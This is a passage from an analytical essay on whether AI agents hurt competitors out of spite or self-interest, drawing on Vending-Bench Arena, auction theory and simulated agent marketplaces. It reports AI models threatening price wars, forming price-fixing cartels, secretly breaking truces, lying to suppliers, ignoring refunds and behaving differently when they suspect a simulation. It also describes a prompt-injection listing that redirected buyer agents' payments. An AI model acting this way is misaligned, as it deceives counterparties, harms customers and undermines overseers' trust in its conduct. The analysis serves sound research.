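- It can make threats. Claude Opus 4.8 often threatened a price war against vendors who charged less than an agreed price.
- It can complain to the management. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI, asked for a penalty against Opus 5.

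Complaints couldn't hurt anyone in the July round. The management sent the same reply to every message, saying that it might or might not act on the report, and it never acted on any. A model without this information may still complain, so complaints can be evidence of a willingness to harm a competitor.

### Why balances fall in company

In September 2026, Andon tested three new models in both versions. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the average balances. (Grok is the model line of Elon Musk's company xAI.)

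| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | 27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | 12% |

Competition alone can lower a vendor's income, so the last column does not show that the models set out to damage each other. Suppose 90 people a day each buy a bottle of water, which costs the vendor $1.50. The only vendor on a street charges $2.50 and earns $90 a day. If two more vendors arrive and charge the same price, each of the three earns $30. If competition then pushes the price down to $2, each earns $15. The first vendor has lost five-sixths of its income, although nobody has lied to it, threatened it or wished it harm.

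The actual drops were much smaller than that. One possible reason is that the models working alone sold far less than they could have. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites Andon's estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 in the solo version, more than four times what GPT-6 Sol made. A vendor that often runs out of stock loses less when a competitor takes some of its customers.

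A model can also do badly in the Arena through its own mistakes. Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in May 2026. It priced a Coke well above the competition and refused to lower the price even when sales stopped, reasoning that this was "premium positioning".

To separate malice from ordinary competition, Andon could replace one of the models with a simple program that keeps its machine stocked, charges sensible prices and never sends an email. If the other vendors earned much more against an equally competitive program than against the model, the model's behaviour beyond stocking and pricing was probably hurting them.

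The averages also come from very few games, with six runs for each solo figure in the table and four games for each Arena figure. Balances vary a lot between runs, and Andon's leaderboard lists a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5's solo average. Opus 5.5's fall was only $1,141, so it could easily be chance.

GPT-6 Sol won three of the four Arena games. If the three models were equally good, there would be about a one-in-three chance of some model winning at least three. GPT-6 Sol's lead in the solo version makes luck a less likely explanation. The $164 gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 in the Arena is very weak evidence of which is the better competitor.

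### The agreement at $2.15

The July round shows more clearly how the models treated each other. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol competed with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and all three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed.

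According to the Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation, but told Sol that it wouldn't report its conduct because it considered it competitive, not fraudulent. Opus 5 then matched the price of $2.14. Sol, which had broken the agreement first, asked the management to fine or disqualify Opus 5.

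The following figures show how much a one-cent difference in price can matter. They assume 90 customers a day, who always choose the cheapest bottle and split evenly between vendors when prices are equal.

| Prices | Sol's daily profit | Opus 5's daily profit | Kimi K3's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charge $2.15 | $19.50 | $19.50 | $19.50 |
| Sol cuts to $2.14 | $57.60 | $0 | $0 |
| Opus 5 also cuts to $2.14 | $28.80 | $28.80 | $0 |
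| Kimi K3 also cuts to $2.14 | $19.20 | $19.20 | $19.20 |

Sol gives up one cent per bottle and sells three times as many. Its competitors lose all their profit on water, but this is selfish harm because Sol's own profit is enough reason to cut its price. The same is true of Opus 5 when it matches the price. In the last row, all three are slightly worse off than at the start, and any of them could gain by dropping to $2.13.

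TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, across all the games, Andon counted 11 truces broken by Opus 5, two by Sol and one by Kimi K3. TechFeed describes two cases. In one, Opus 5 offered to end a price war while planning, in its private reasoning, to keep undercutting on the highest-margin products. In the other, it abandoned an agreement with Kimi K3 and didn't mention this for a week, while both competitors were undercutting Kimi K3. A vendor that cared only about its own balance could have had good reason for both betrayals.

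Press accounts disagree about who won. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) puts Opus 5 first with an average of $11,182. TechRepublic reports that Sol won but also presents that figure as the result of the competition. The figure comes from Andon Labs' leaderboard for the solo version.

TechFeed reports that in the Arena, Sol made about $7,400, Opus 5 $7,000 and Kimi K3 $3,200. It was summarising another outlet's article, so these figures may be wrong. If they are right, Opus 5 made about 37 per cent less than it did alone and Sol about 23 per cent less, so Sol overtook Opus 5. Opus 5 broke the most truces and didn't win, but a gap of $400 is too small to show that breaking them was a bad strategy.

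### When a low price is spiteful

A vendor can most obviously hurt both itself and its competitors by selling below cost. Suppose a price war has brought all three vendors down to $1.60, so that each sells 30 bottles and makes $3 a day. One of them then drops to $1.45. It sells all 90 bottles at a loss of five cents each, so it loses $4.50 that day while its competitors make nothing. It is $7.50 worse off than before, and each competitor is $3 worse off. This is spite, but the vendor also falls behind its competitors because it loses more than they do.

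Spite would cost a vendor less profit if some people always used the nearest machine. Suppose there are two vendors, each with 40 such customers, and another 60 people who look for the lowest price. Each sale costs the vendor $1.50, and the competitor charges $2. A vendor that charges $3 sells only to its own 40 customers and makes $60. If it charges $1.99, it sells to 100 people but makes only $49, while the competitor's profit falls from $50 to $20. Giving up $11 to cost the competitor $30 helps the vendor if a developer keeps the one with the bigger lead, but not if only its own balance counts. Such opportunities will be rare in the Arena, where nearly everyone looks for the lowest price, but they are probably more common on real streets.

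A vendor may also accept losses now to drive a competitor out and raise prices later. Opus 4.8 had something like this in mind when it told a vendor called Eastport that, in a price war, it and a third vendor had deeper reserves and Eastport would "bleed out first". If the plan worked, Opus 4.8 could finish the year with more money than it would have without a price war, and the price war would have been selfish rather than spiteful. If the plan failed, everyone would have ended up poorer. Daily profits don't show which of these happened, so the test has to use the final balance.

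The threat itself costs only an email. It works like the commitment devices discussed earlier, though Opus 4.8 might simply have been bluffing.

Here is how the other acts come out.

| Act | Effect on the vendor that does it | Effect on the competitor | Type of act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending a competitor to an expensive supplier | Gains customers if the competitor has to charge more | Pays more for stock | Selfish harm |
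| Selling stock to a competitor at a markup | Earns the markup | Pays a high price but has something to sell | Often mutual benefit |
| Offering discounts to those who follow its prices | Earns wholesale income and faces less competition | Saves on stock but loses control of its prices | Mutual benefit or selfish harm, depending on the terms |
| Complaining to a management that never acts | Wastes a message | None | Failed attempt at harm |

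The second row sounds kinder than the case it comes from. According to Futurism, Opus 4.6 sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. A competitor that could resell them for more than it paid was still better off than with an empty machine. Refusing to sell would have been closer to spite, since Opus 4.6 would have given up the markup to keep the competitor's machine empty. Even then, it might have gained more from winning the competitor's customers than it lost in markup.

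False advice does the liar almost no harm and can bring in customers, so a purely selfish vendor has good reason to try it. It could become spiteful if lying hurt the liar, for example if vendors who discovered the lie stopped trading with the liar.

### Cartels

Vendors can help each other through the same channels they use to hurt each other. If a price war has brought the price of water down to $1.60, an agreement to charge $2.15 raises each vendor's daily profit from $3 to $19.50. The rivals are then cooperating at the expense of their customers, who pay 55 cents more per bottle.

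The models have repeatedly agreed with competitors to fix prices. In the early 2026 round, Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water, according to Claude World, a website about Anthropic's models. After joining another agreement, Opus 4.8 raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34 per cent. Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games.

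Andon Labs reports that Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five games between Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12.

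Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, which may explain part of the difference. But even after adjusting for this, it sent more than twice as many emails about coordinating prices.

Cartels didn't bring obvious success. Fable 5 finished last in its five games. Opus 5.5, which stayed out of cartels, made about $1,100 more in the Arena than TechFeed reports for Opus 5, which always took part in them. But the two Opus models faced different opponents, so we can't tell how much either gained or lost by taking part or staying out.

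The way a developer scores AI vendors affects whether they have reason to form a cartel. If all the vendors gain equally from it, their relative payoffs don't change, so an agent scored on relative payoff has no reason to join unless it expects to gain more than the others, perhaps by cheating. An agent scored on absolute payoff, meaning its own balance, has a strong reason to join. A developer who uses absolute payoff to avoid rewarding spite may therefore reward price-fixing, and would need a separate rule against it.

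### Misconduct without competitors

Several models also cheated their suppliers and customers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 also lied to suppliers. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose.

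Lying to a supplier raises the vendor's balance at the supplier's expense, so it is selfish. Opus 5.5 invented its price list in a run with no competitors, so competition can't have prompted that lie.

Refunds are similar. Across the six July games, Opus 5 refunded customers $8.54 and Sol refunded $655, according to TechRepublic, a difference of about $108 a game. In one game, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. That reasoning would apply equally to a vendor with no competitors.

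Cheating a supplier can hurt rivals, because lower costs help a vendor undercut them. But a model that behaves badly in the Arena may do the same without competitors, and its solo runs are the natural way to check whether it does.

### No selection, and a simulated world

The Arena can't show whether competition makes models more spiteful, because its results don't affect which behaviour persists within the experiment. Andon doesn't retrain the winners or discard the losers.

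Developers notice the results. Blockchain News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* reports that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicised the win. If such results influenced which models companies bought or developed further, the Arena would become part of a selection process, which in this case would have favoured the more honest model.

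A model could have reason to harm a rival at its own expense if its mission is to make more money than the other models, as TechRepublic describes it. Andon's description gives no such reason, because the instructions it has published for the solo version mention only the model's own balance, and it says that Arena scoring is individual too.

The models may also behave differently because they suspect they are in a simulation, so their conduct may be a poor guide to how they would run a real shop. Opus 4.8 reasoned that coordinating prices by message was allowed "in this sim". Fable 5 thought it could reasonably skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation.

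Suspicion can also improve a model's behaviour. Opus 4.8 once declined to collude because doing so was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs thinks such refusals came from fear of the consequences rather than ethical objections. If so, a model might behave worse in a real business where it expected nobody to check. According to TechFeed, Andon's chief executive, Lukas Petersson, argues that nobody has established whether models can reliably tell a benchmark from real operations.

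### A version that would test for spite

A small change to the Arena would make it a much better test of spite. After the last sale of the year, each vendor could secretly pay $200 to remove $600 from a competitor's balance. If vendors could do this earlier, they might attack to win the victim's customers, which would be selfish rather than spiteful, or hold back for fear of revenge.

With three vendors, the attack lowers the attacker's payoff by $200 and its rivals' average by $300, so the attacker's relative payoff rises by $100. It would also let the attacker overtake a rival less than $400 ahead. Grok 4.7 finished $164 behind Opus 5.5 on average in September, so an attack would have put it ahead of Opus 5.5.

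Andon could tell some vendors that only their balance counts and others that only their rank counts. It could also vary whether the victim is a competitor or an unranked vendor in another city.

| | Only the balance counts | Only the rank counts |
|---|---|---|
| **The victim is in the ranking** | An attack suggests spite or a mistake | An attack can be a sensible way to gain a place |
| **The victim is outside the ranking** | An attack suggests spite or a mistake | An attack suggests spite or a mistake |

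Andon could estimate how often models choose an option for no good reason by adding one that costs $200 and does nothing. If models chose it as often as the attack, the attacks would be poor evidence of spite.

This would show how models respond to an incentive, but not whether selection changes them. To test that, Andon would need two lines of models or prompts. In one, it would keep and copy the vendors with the largest balances, and in the other, those with the highest ranks. After several generations, vendors from both lines would play a final game in which only their own balance counted. If vendors from the second line still attacked more often, selection on rank would have produced a habit of attacking that persisted after rank stopped counting.

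Such an experiment would need many more than four games. If 5 per cent of vendors from one line attacked and 25 per cent from the other, Andon would need about 50 independent games per line to have a good chance of detecting the difference, counting only one vendor per game. A solo year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees, so 50 games with three vendors each would cost roughly $15,600 per line if a vendor's year in Arena costs the same. Starting each game in the final week, with the machines stocked and the balances set in advance, would cost far less.

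## Auctions and marketplaces run between agents

A vendor can take a rival's customers by charging less, but it is often hard to tell how much each vendor loses as a result. Auctions are easier to analyse because their rules determine exactly how one bidder's action changes what another pays.

When a shop sells an e-book at a fixed price of $5 and never runs out, two AI agents thinking of buying it have no payoff channel between them, because each can buy the book for $5 whatever the other does. This is true even if a developer ranks the agents by how much value they get for their money.

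If the shop sells printed books for $5 and has only one left, an agent that values the book at $4 could buy it anyway to keep it from a rival that values it at $10. The buyer would lose $1 and the rival would miss out on a profit of $5. A fixed price therefore fully prevents buyers from affecting each other's payoffs only when there is enough stock for everyone.

### How a losing bid can hurt the winner

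In a *second-price auction*, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder that cares only about its own profit should bid exactly what the item is worth to it. Bidding less risks losing the item when its price is below that value, and bidding more risks winning at a price above it. If the bidder would win either way, changing its bid doesn't change what it pays, because the highest competing bid sets the price.

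In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, so a spiteful bidder can bid more than it thinks the item is worth to make a winning rival pay more. Suppose an agent values an item at 4 and has one rival, which bids its true value. The agent can bid its own true value of 4 or raise its bid to 9.

| Rival's value and bid | Profits if the agent bids 4 | Profits if the agent bids 9 | Change in the agent's relative payoff |
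|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agent 0, rival 6 | Agent 0, rival 1 | +5 |
| 7 | Agent 0, rival 3 | Agent −3, rival 0 | 0 |

If the rival bids 10, the agent cuts the rival's profit from 6 to 1 at no cost to itself. If the rival bids 7, the agent wins by accident, pays 7 for something worth 4 to it, and loses 3. But the rival also loses the 3 it would have made, so the agent is no further behind.

In general, against a single honest rival, an agent that overbids and loses makes the rival pay more, and one that overbids and wins loses as much as the rival does. If a developer keeps whichever of two bidding agents earns more, overbidding therefore never lowers an agent's chance of being kept and sometimes raises it. In a field of ten, winning by overbidding would be a serious mistake, because the agent would lose 3 points while its rivals' average would fall by only a third of a point.

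### How high to bid

An agent usually doesn't know its rival's bid, so it has to balance the chance of raising the rival's price against the risk of winning. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2005) analyses bidders that maximise 1 − *a* times their own profit minus *a* times their competitors' profit. An agent with *a* = 0 is selfish, and one with *a* = 1 cares only about hurting its rivals. At *a* = 1/2, an agent with one rival cares only about relative payoff.

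With two bidders whose values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with value *v* bids

$$\beta(v) = \frac{v + a}{1 + a}$$

in equilibrium. At *a* = 1/2, a value of 0.4 leads to a bid of 0.6.

To see why, suppose the rival follows the rule β, and the agent picks a value *x* to imitate and bids β(*x*). It then wins whenever the rival's value *y* is below *x*. Its expected score is

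$$(1-a)\int_0^x \big(v-\beta(y)\big)\,dy \;-\; a\int_x^1 \big(y-\beta(x)\big)\,dy .$$

The first integral covers the cases where the agent wins and pays the rival's bid, and the second covers those where the rival wins and pays the agent's bid.

Raising *x* slightly has three effects. The agent now beats a rival with value *x*, which changes its own weighted profit by (1 − *a*)(*v* − β(*x*)). Denying that rival its profit adds *a*(*x* − β(*x*)). And every rival with a higher value now pays more, which adds *a*(1 − *x*)β′(*x*), where β′ is the slope of the bidding rule. In equilibrium, the agent can't do better than to bid according to its real value, so the three effects must add up to zero when *x* = *v*. This gives

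$$\beta(v) - v = a(1-v)\,\beta'(v).$$

The left side is how much the agent overbids. The straight line above satisfies the equation, and every other solution goes to infinity as *v* approaches 1. For a value of 0.4 and *a* = 1/2, the slope is 2/3 and the right side is ½ × 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.2, which equals the bid of 0.6 minus the value of 0.4.

Agents with low values overbid the most. At *a* = 1/2, an agent that values the item at 0 bids 1/3, while an agent that values it at 1 bids its true value. The agent with a value of 0 will probably lose, so its bid is likely to set the price the winner pays. No rival will outbid the agent with a value of 1, so it can't raise anyone else's price by overbidding.

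Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, derive the same line with a different weighting. They find that the bid does not depend on the number of bidders, provided that how much each cares about the winner's profit stays the same. But if a developer scores agents on relative payoff, each rival's payoff in a field of *N* agents counts only 1/(*N* − 1) as much as the agent's own, which makes *a* equal to 1/*N*. An agent with a value of 0.4 then bids 0.60 against one rival, about 0.45 in a field of ten and about 0.41 in a field of a hundred.

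### First-price auctions

In a *first-price auction*, the winner pays its own bid. A losing bid doesn't affect the price, so an agent can hurt a rival only by winning. If a rival values the item at 10 and bids 6, an agent that values it at 4 must bid just over 6 to stop the rival. The agent loses slightly more than 2, and the rival misses out on a profit of 4. This improves the agent's relative payoff with two bidders, but not with three or more.

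Selfish bidders in this kind of auction bid less than the item is worth to them, because otherwise winning would bring no profit. Under the same assumptions as before, the equilibrium bid is *v*/(2 − *a*), which is half the agent's value when the agent is selfish and two-thirds when *a* = 1/2. Spite raises the bid because winning also denies the rival a profit.

The following table uses these formulas to compare the two auctions. Revenue is the average price the seller receives.

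| Spitefulness of both bidders | Second-price bid at value 0.4 | First-price bid at value 0.4 | Second-price revenue | First-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| *a* = 1/2 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| *a* = 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When both bidders are equally spiteful, the one with the higher value still wins, and the seller collects what the bidders lose. At *a* = 1/2, a bidder's average profit drops from 0.17 to 0.11 in the first-price auction and to 0.06 in the second-price auction, and neither bidder gains on the other. Brandt and colleagues show that second-price auctions bring in more money than first-price auctions whenever bidders want to hurt each other but still care about their own profit. A marketplace that takes a commission may therefore have little reason to discourage spite.

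Sharma and Sandholm (2010) found in *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* that when bidders differ in how spiteful they are, the item may go to a bidder that values it less. For example, an agent that cares only about relative payoff and faces one honest rival does best by bidding halfway between its value and 1. With a value of 0.4, it bids 0.7 and beats a rival that values the item at 0.6.

### Do real bidders do this?

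In laboratory second-price auctions, people often bid more than the item is worth to them. Morgan and colleagues argue that spite explains this better than risk aversion, the main alternative explanation. Both explain high bids in first-price auctions equally well, but risk aversion gives bidders no reason to bid above their value in a second-price auction. Alternatively, people may overbid by mistake and rarely lose enough money to notice.

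Two later experiments support the spite explanation. *Spite vs. risk* found that spite fitted bids better than risk aversion did in a second-price auction where losers also pay. In *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*, participants knew what the item was worth to the other bidders. The results broadly matched a theory in which people overbid when they know a rival values the item more.

Companies may also have commercial reasons to raise a competitor's costs. *Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes Israel's 2020 auction of 5G radio frequencies. Cellcom, one of the three bidders, paid 30 per cent more than its competitor Pelephone for a worse set of frequencies. Cellcom's chief executive wrote that "we chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". A court rejected Cellcom's challenge to the auction.

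The chief executive of a company that overpaid isn't an impartial source, but some spectrum auctions do make it easy for a company to harm its rivals. They end with an extra round in which a company that is already sure of its own frequencies can bid again. If no frequencies are left, those bids can only increase what the other companies pay.

### Vindictive bidding for advertisements

Search engines have used a similar rule to sell advertising. Advertisers bid for each click. The highest bidder gets the top place on the page, the next highest gets the place below, and each pays the bid of the advertiser just below it. Zhou and Lukose (2006), in *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, call bidding vindictive when an advertiser uses its bid to make a competitor pay more without changing its own payment.

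In one example, a click is worth $1 to the top advertiser and 50 cents to the runner-up, and the top place gets twice as many clicks as the second. The top advertiser bids $1, the runner-up bids 50 cents, and a third advertiser bids 10 cents. For each click, the top two each pay the next bid below their own. If the runner-up raises its bid to 99 cents, the top advertiser's profit per click falls from 50 cents to 1 cent, while the runner-up still pays 10 cents.

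The top advertiser can retaliate by cutting its bid to 98 cents. It then drops to the lower place, where it pays 10 cents a click, while its attacker pays 98 cents for clicks worth 50. This gives the attacker a reason to undercut too, and the bids fall until they reach 56 and 55 cents, where the top advertiser no longer gains by moving to the lower place. It ends up paying 55 cents a click instead of the original 50, so retaliation removes most of the harm.

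Budgets give the attacker a better reason to drive up the top advertiser's price. If the top advertiser can spend $100 a day, that pays for 200 clicks at 50 cents but only about 101 at 99 cents. Once the budget runs out, the attacker can take the top place at the third advertiser's bid of 10 cents. An attack that works this way is selfish, because the attacker gets cheaper or better advertising.

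Zhou and Lukose looked for signs of vindictive bidding in 55 search terms related to "inkjet", using public data from Overture, a company that ran such auctions. Among the top seven bids for each term, about 40 per cent of neighbouring bids were equal or one cent apart. They also mention bidding software with a rule called Gap Jammer that bid this way.

Many of the narrow gaps probably came from vindictive bidding, since an advertiser that pays the bid below its own saves nothing by lowering its bid to a cent above that one. But the data doesn't show which advertiser moved its bid towards the other's, and some gaps may have come from a habit formed under earlier rules. Overture originally ran first-price auctions, in which advertisers paid their own bids, and *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* describes software that cut an advertiser's bid from 80 cents to 61 when the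 next bid was 60. Such cuts also left one-cent gaps, but their purpose was to save money.

Google has moved much of its display advertising, the banners on other companies' websites, to first-price auctions, in which a losing bid can't raise the winner's price. In its search advertising, the price still depends partly on the advertiser ranked below, so vindictive bidding is probably still possible there. It is harder than in 2006 because the price also depends on the quality of the advertisements and competitors' bids are no longer public. An attacker has to guess how high it can bid without outranking its target, and if it guesses too high, it wins a place that costs more than it is worth.

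### What fixed prices can and can't prevent

Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan studied whether a marketplace could design an auction for one item in which honest bidders never lose money, honesty is the most profitable policy, and no bidder can lower another's profit while keeping its own the same and helping nobody else.

A proof shows that only one kind of auction rule works when bidders may want to hurt each other. The seller must put the bidders in a fixed order and offer each in turn a fixed price to take or leave, and the first to accept gets the item. No other rule works because the winner's price can't depend on any losing bid, or a loser could change its bid to hurt the winner.

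With this protection, the item may not go to the agent that values it most. If the first agent in line values the item at 6 and is offered it at 5, it will buy the item before an agent that values it at 10 gets a chance. Aradhye and colleagues also show that if the rule has to treat all bidders alike, or must never let a lower bid beat a higher one, the only way to keep this protection is never to sell the item.

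Fixed prices also don't stop an agent from harming another at a loss to itself. The agent that bought the last book for $5, although it valued the book at $4, was offered a fixed price. To prevent that too, the shop needs more books.

### Offers and messages in Magentic Marketplace

Researchers have begun to simulate marketplaces where AI agents buy and sell. The rules are looser than in an auction, because agents can search, chat and make offers in any order. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built such a market in *Magentic Marketplace*.

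In the simulation, some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses, which are either restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer wants one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating, and gets no value from an order that leaves anything out. The customer's agent searches for businesses, asks them questions, receives offers and pays for one.

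Customers' agents accepted the first offer to arrive between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and almost never accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage, although it was only 4.5-fold in the least biased case, when GPT-4.1 was choosing a contractor. A seller's agent can therefore take sales from a better or cheaper rival by replying faster. This is selfish harm, because the faster seller gets the sale.

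A business's position in the search results mattered less. When three identical businesses appeared in a list, the strongest models chose each about equally often. One small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the third business about 57 per cent of the time for restaurants and 67 per cent for contractors.

Longer lists of search results also led to worse choices. When the list grew from 3 businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. A seller might be able to exploit this by filling the results with useless listings, but it would gain only if customers then chose it more often.

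The researchers also tested messages that attack rivals. One restaurant's description warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. Another contained a *prompt injection*, text that imitates an instruction to the model reading it. It was a fake emergency alert falsely claiming that health officials had closed a named competitor after an *E. coli* outbreak.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost completely ignored the manipulative descriptions. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, prompt injections often diverted every payment to the manipulative business. All these models are at least a year old, and newer ones may react differently. The researchers wrote the descriptions, so the experiment shows how a seller could harm a rival but not how often an AI seller would try.

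A restaurant's false health warning is selfish if it brings that restaurant customers, but would be spiteful if it scared customers away from every restaurant, including the one that wrote it. The experiment measured payments to the manipulative business, so it doesn't show how much each competitor lost.

### Limited stock, reviews and false identities

In a market for used goods, sellers often have only one of each item. In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market with 100 agents that both buy and sell, using items from a public sample of eBay listings. After 30 simulated days, they copied the market and let each of five models control the same 20 agents for another week. Some of these agents received ordinary instructions, some had deadlines, and some were told to exploit other traders.

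Even with ordinary instructions, every model sometimes tried to promise one item to several buyers. With instructions to exploit others, 33.4 per cent of the sellers' agreed deals went through despite a missing item or an exaggerated condition, up from 15.4 per cent. Average weekly earnings per agent rose from $20 to $33, mostly from selling things the agents didn't have.

The direct victims were buyers, who are counterparties. Honest sellers may also have lost customers to sellers of imaginary goods, but Wang and colleagues didn't measure this. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes another simulation in which dishonest sellers could harm honest ones in the same way. Buyers there have limited budgets and sellers may lie about quality, so money spent on a bad product can't go to an honest seller.

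A buyer can also use limited stock against a rival buyer. It could get a seller to accept its offer on an item it doesn't want, then never complete the purchase. In BazaarBench, this would depend on the seller keeping its promise and turning other buyers away, because the platform doesn't reserve an item when the seller accepts an offer.

Agents can also harm competitors through reviews, though this can be expensive. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) simulates a used-car market in which a seller's reputation is the share of good reviews among its last ten, and only buyers can leave reviews. If a competing seller could also buy cars, it could buy one and leave an unfair bad review. This would lower a perfect reputation from 100 to 90 per cent, but the competitor would have to pay for a car it didn't want. Sellers in that market can't buy cars, so they can't do this. In BazaarBench,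 the same agents can buy, sell, rate each other and report each other to the platform, so an agent there could try it.

Agent Bazaar tests false identities by having one dishonest seller control several of the twelve seller accounts and advertise poor cars as good ones. When an account's reputation falls below 30 per cent, the seller replaces the account with a new one whose reputation starts at 80 per cent. As the number of dishonest accounts rose from three to nine, purchases fell from about ten per round to six.

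This could be because fraud by one seller scares buyers away from honest ones, or because there were fewer good cars to buy, since the dishonest accounts replaced honest sellers. When there were nine dishonest accounts, they took between 10 and 17 per cent of revenue and the three honest sellers took the rest, so each honest seller may well have sold more cars than before. Adding dishonest accounts while keeping the number of honest sellers the same would help separate the two explanations.

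### Selling below cost

Karten and colleagues also ran a market that comes closer to spite. Five firms sell the same product for a simulated year, paying $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads. Each customer compares a few firms and buys from the cheapest, much as in Vending-Bench Arena. A firm that runs out of money leaves the market permanently. These are the results when customers compared three firms.

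| Model running the firms | Firms that went bankrupt | Average price at the end, as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

Gemini's firms undercut each other until they were selling at a loss, and GPT-5.4's followed a similar pattern. This hurt every firm at first, but a survivor may have recovered its losses later through the high prices in the table, as a survivor of the price war that Opus 4.8 threatened could have done. Each row covers only three runs, or 15 firms.

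Bankruptcy is a form of selection, since it determines which firms remain. It depends on a firm's own cash, not its rank, but a firm still benefits when its rivals fail because it then faces less competition. Nobody copied the surviving firms' strategies into a new market, so the experiment doesn't show whether copying them would make below-cost pricing more common.

Rivals probably didn't cause all of the bankruptcies. When each customer looked at only one firm, a firm couldn't win sales from the others by undercutting them. Between 13 and 20 per cent of firms still went bankrupt, even though three of the five had instructions to keep their prices above cost. When customers compared all five firms, every model had a failure rate above 65 per cent, even when all five firms had those instructions.

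None of these marketplace studies compared what an agent lost by a harmful act with what its rivals lost, and it seems no study of a live market has either. In Project Deal, agents spent a week trading real goods for their users, but Wang and colleagues describe it as a study of trading and of how the choice of model affected users' deals.

The comparison wouldn't be difficult to make in a simulation. BazaarBench already saves the state of its market so that researchers can start several copies from the same point. In a market like Karten and colleagues', they could let a firm sell below cost in one copy and make it charge a profitable price in another. Comparing the firms' final balances would show whether the price cut was spiteful and whether selection on relative payoff could reward it. Demand varies randomly from day to day, so researchers would need to repeat the comparison from many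 starting points.

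## Negotiations between AI agents

In a negotiation, an agent can lower a rival's payoff just by refusing a deal the rival wants, unless the rival can get an equally good deal elsewhere. To hurt a rival at an auction, an agent has to bid, and it may end up paying for something it doesn't want.

Refusing a worthwhile deal deprives both sides of what they would have gained, so it is spiteful unless it brings the refuser some later benefit. Selection can favour refusal for the harm it does to the counterparty only if the counterparty is also a rival. The vendors that agreed on truces in Vending-Bench Arena were competitors, but an agent buying a sofa for its user usually isn't competing with the seller.

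### Splitting 100

Economists study refusals with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. A final offer on a price works the same way. If a phone is worth $600 to the buyer and $500 to the seller, a sale makes them $100 better off in total, and the price determines how they share it.

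Suppose the proposer offers the responder *x* out of a sum of 100. As *Strategy intervention for the evolution of fairness* (2017) points out, a responder that cares only about its own payoff should accept any offer above zero. A proposer that knows this will offer as little as the rules allow.

Now suppose a developer compares the responder with the average of the other agents in a pool of *N*, and the pool includes the proposer. Accepting adds *x* to the responder's payoff and (100 − *x*)/(*N* − 1) to its rivals' average. The responder does better to refuse when the second amount is larger:

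$$x < \frac{100-x}{N-1}, \quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad x < \frac{100}{N}.$$

This is the earlier threshold *h* > *c*(*N* − 1), because refusing costs the responder *x* and the proposer 100 − *x*.

| Agents in the pool | Refusing helps if the offer is below | Change in relative payoff from refusing an offer of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | +90 |
| 10 | 10 | +5.6 |
| 100 | 1 | −4.0 |

The proposer also has a limit, since it rises relative to the pool's average only if it keeps more than 100/*N*. In a pool of ten, any split that gives each agent more than 10 improves both agents' standing and lowers that of the other eight. In a pool of two, as when a developer compares two agents only with each other, one can get ahead only if the other falls behind. No split can then improve both agents' standing, and an even split leaves it unchanged, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

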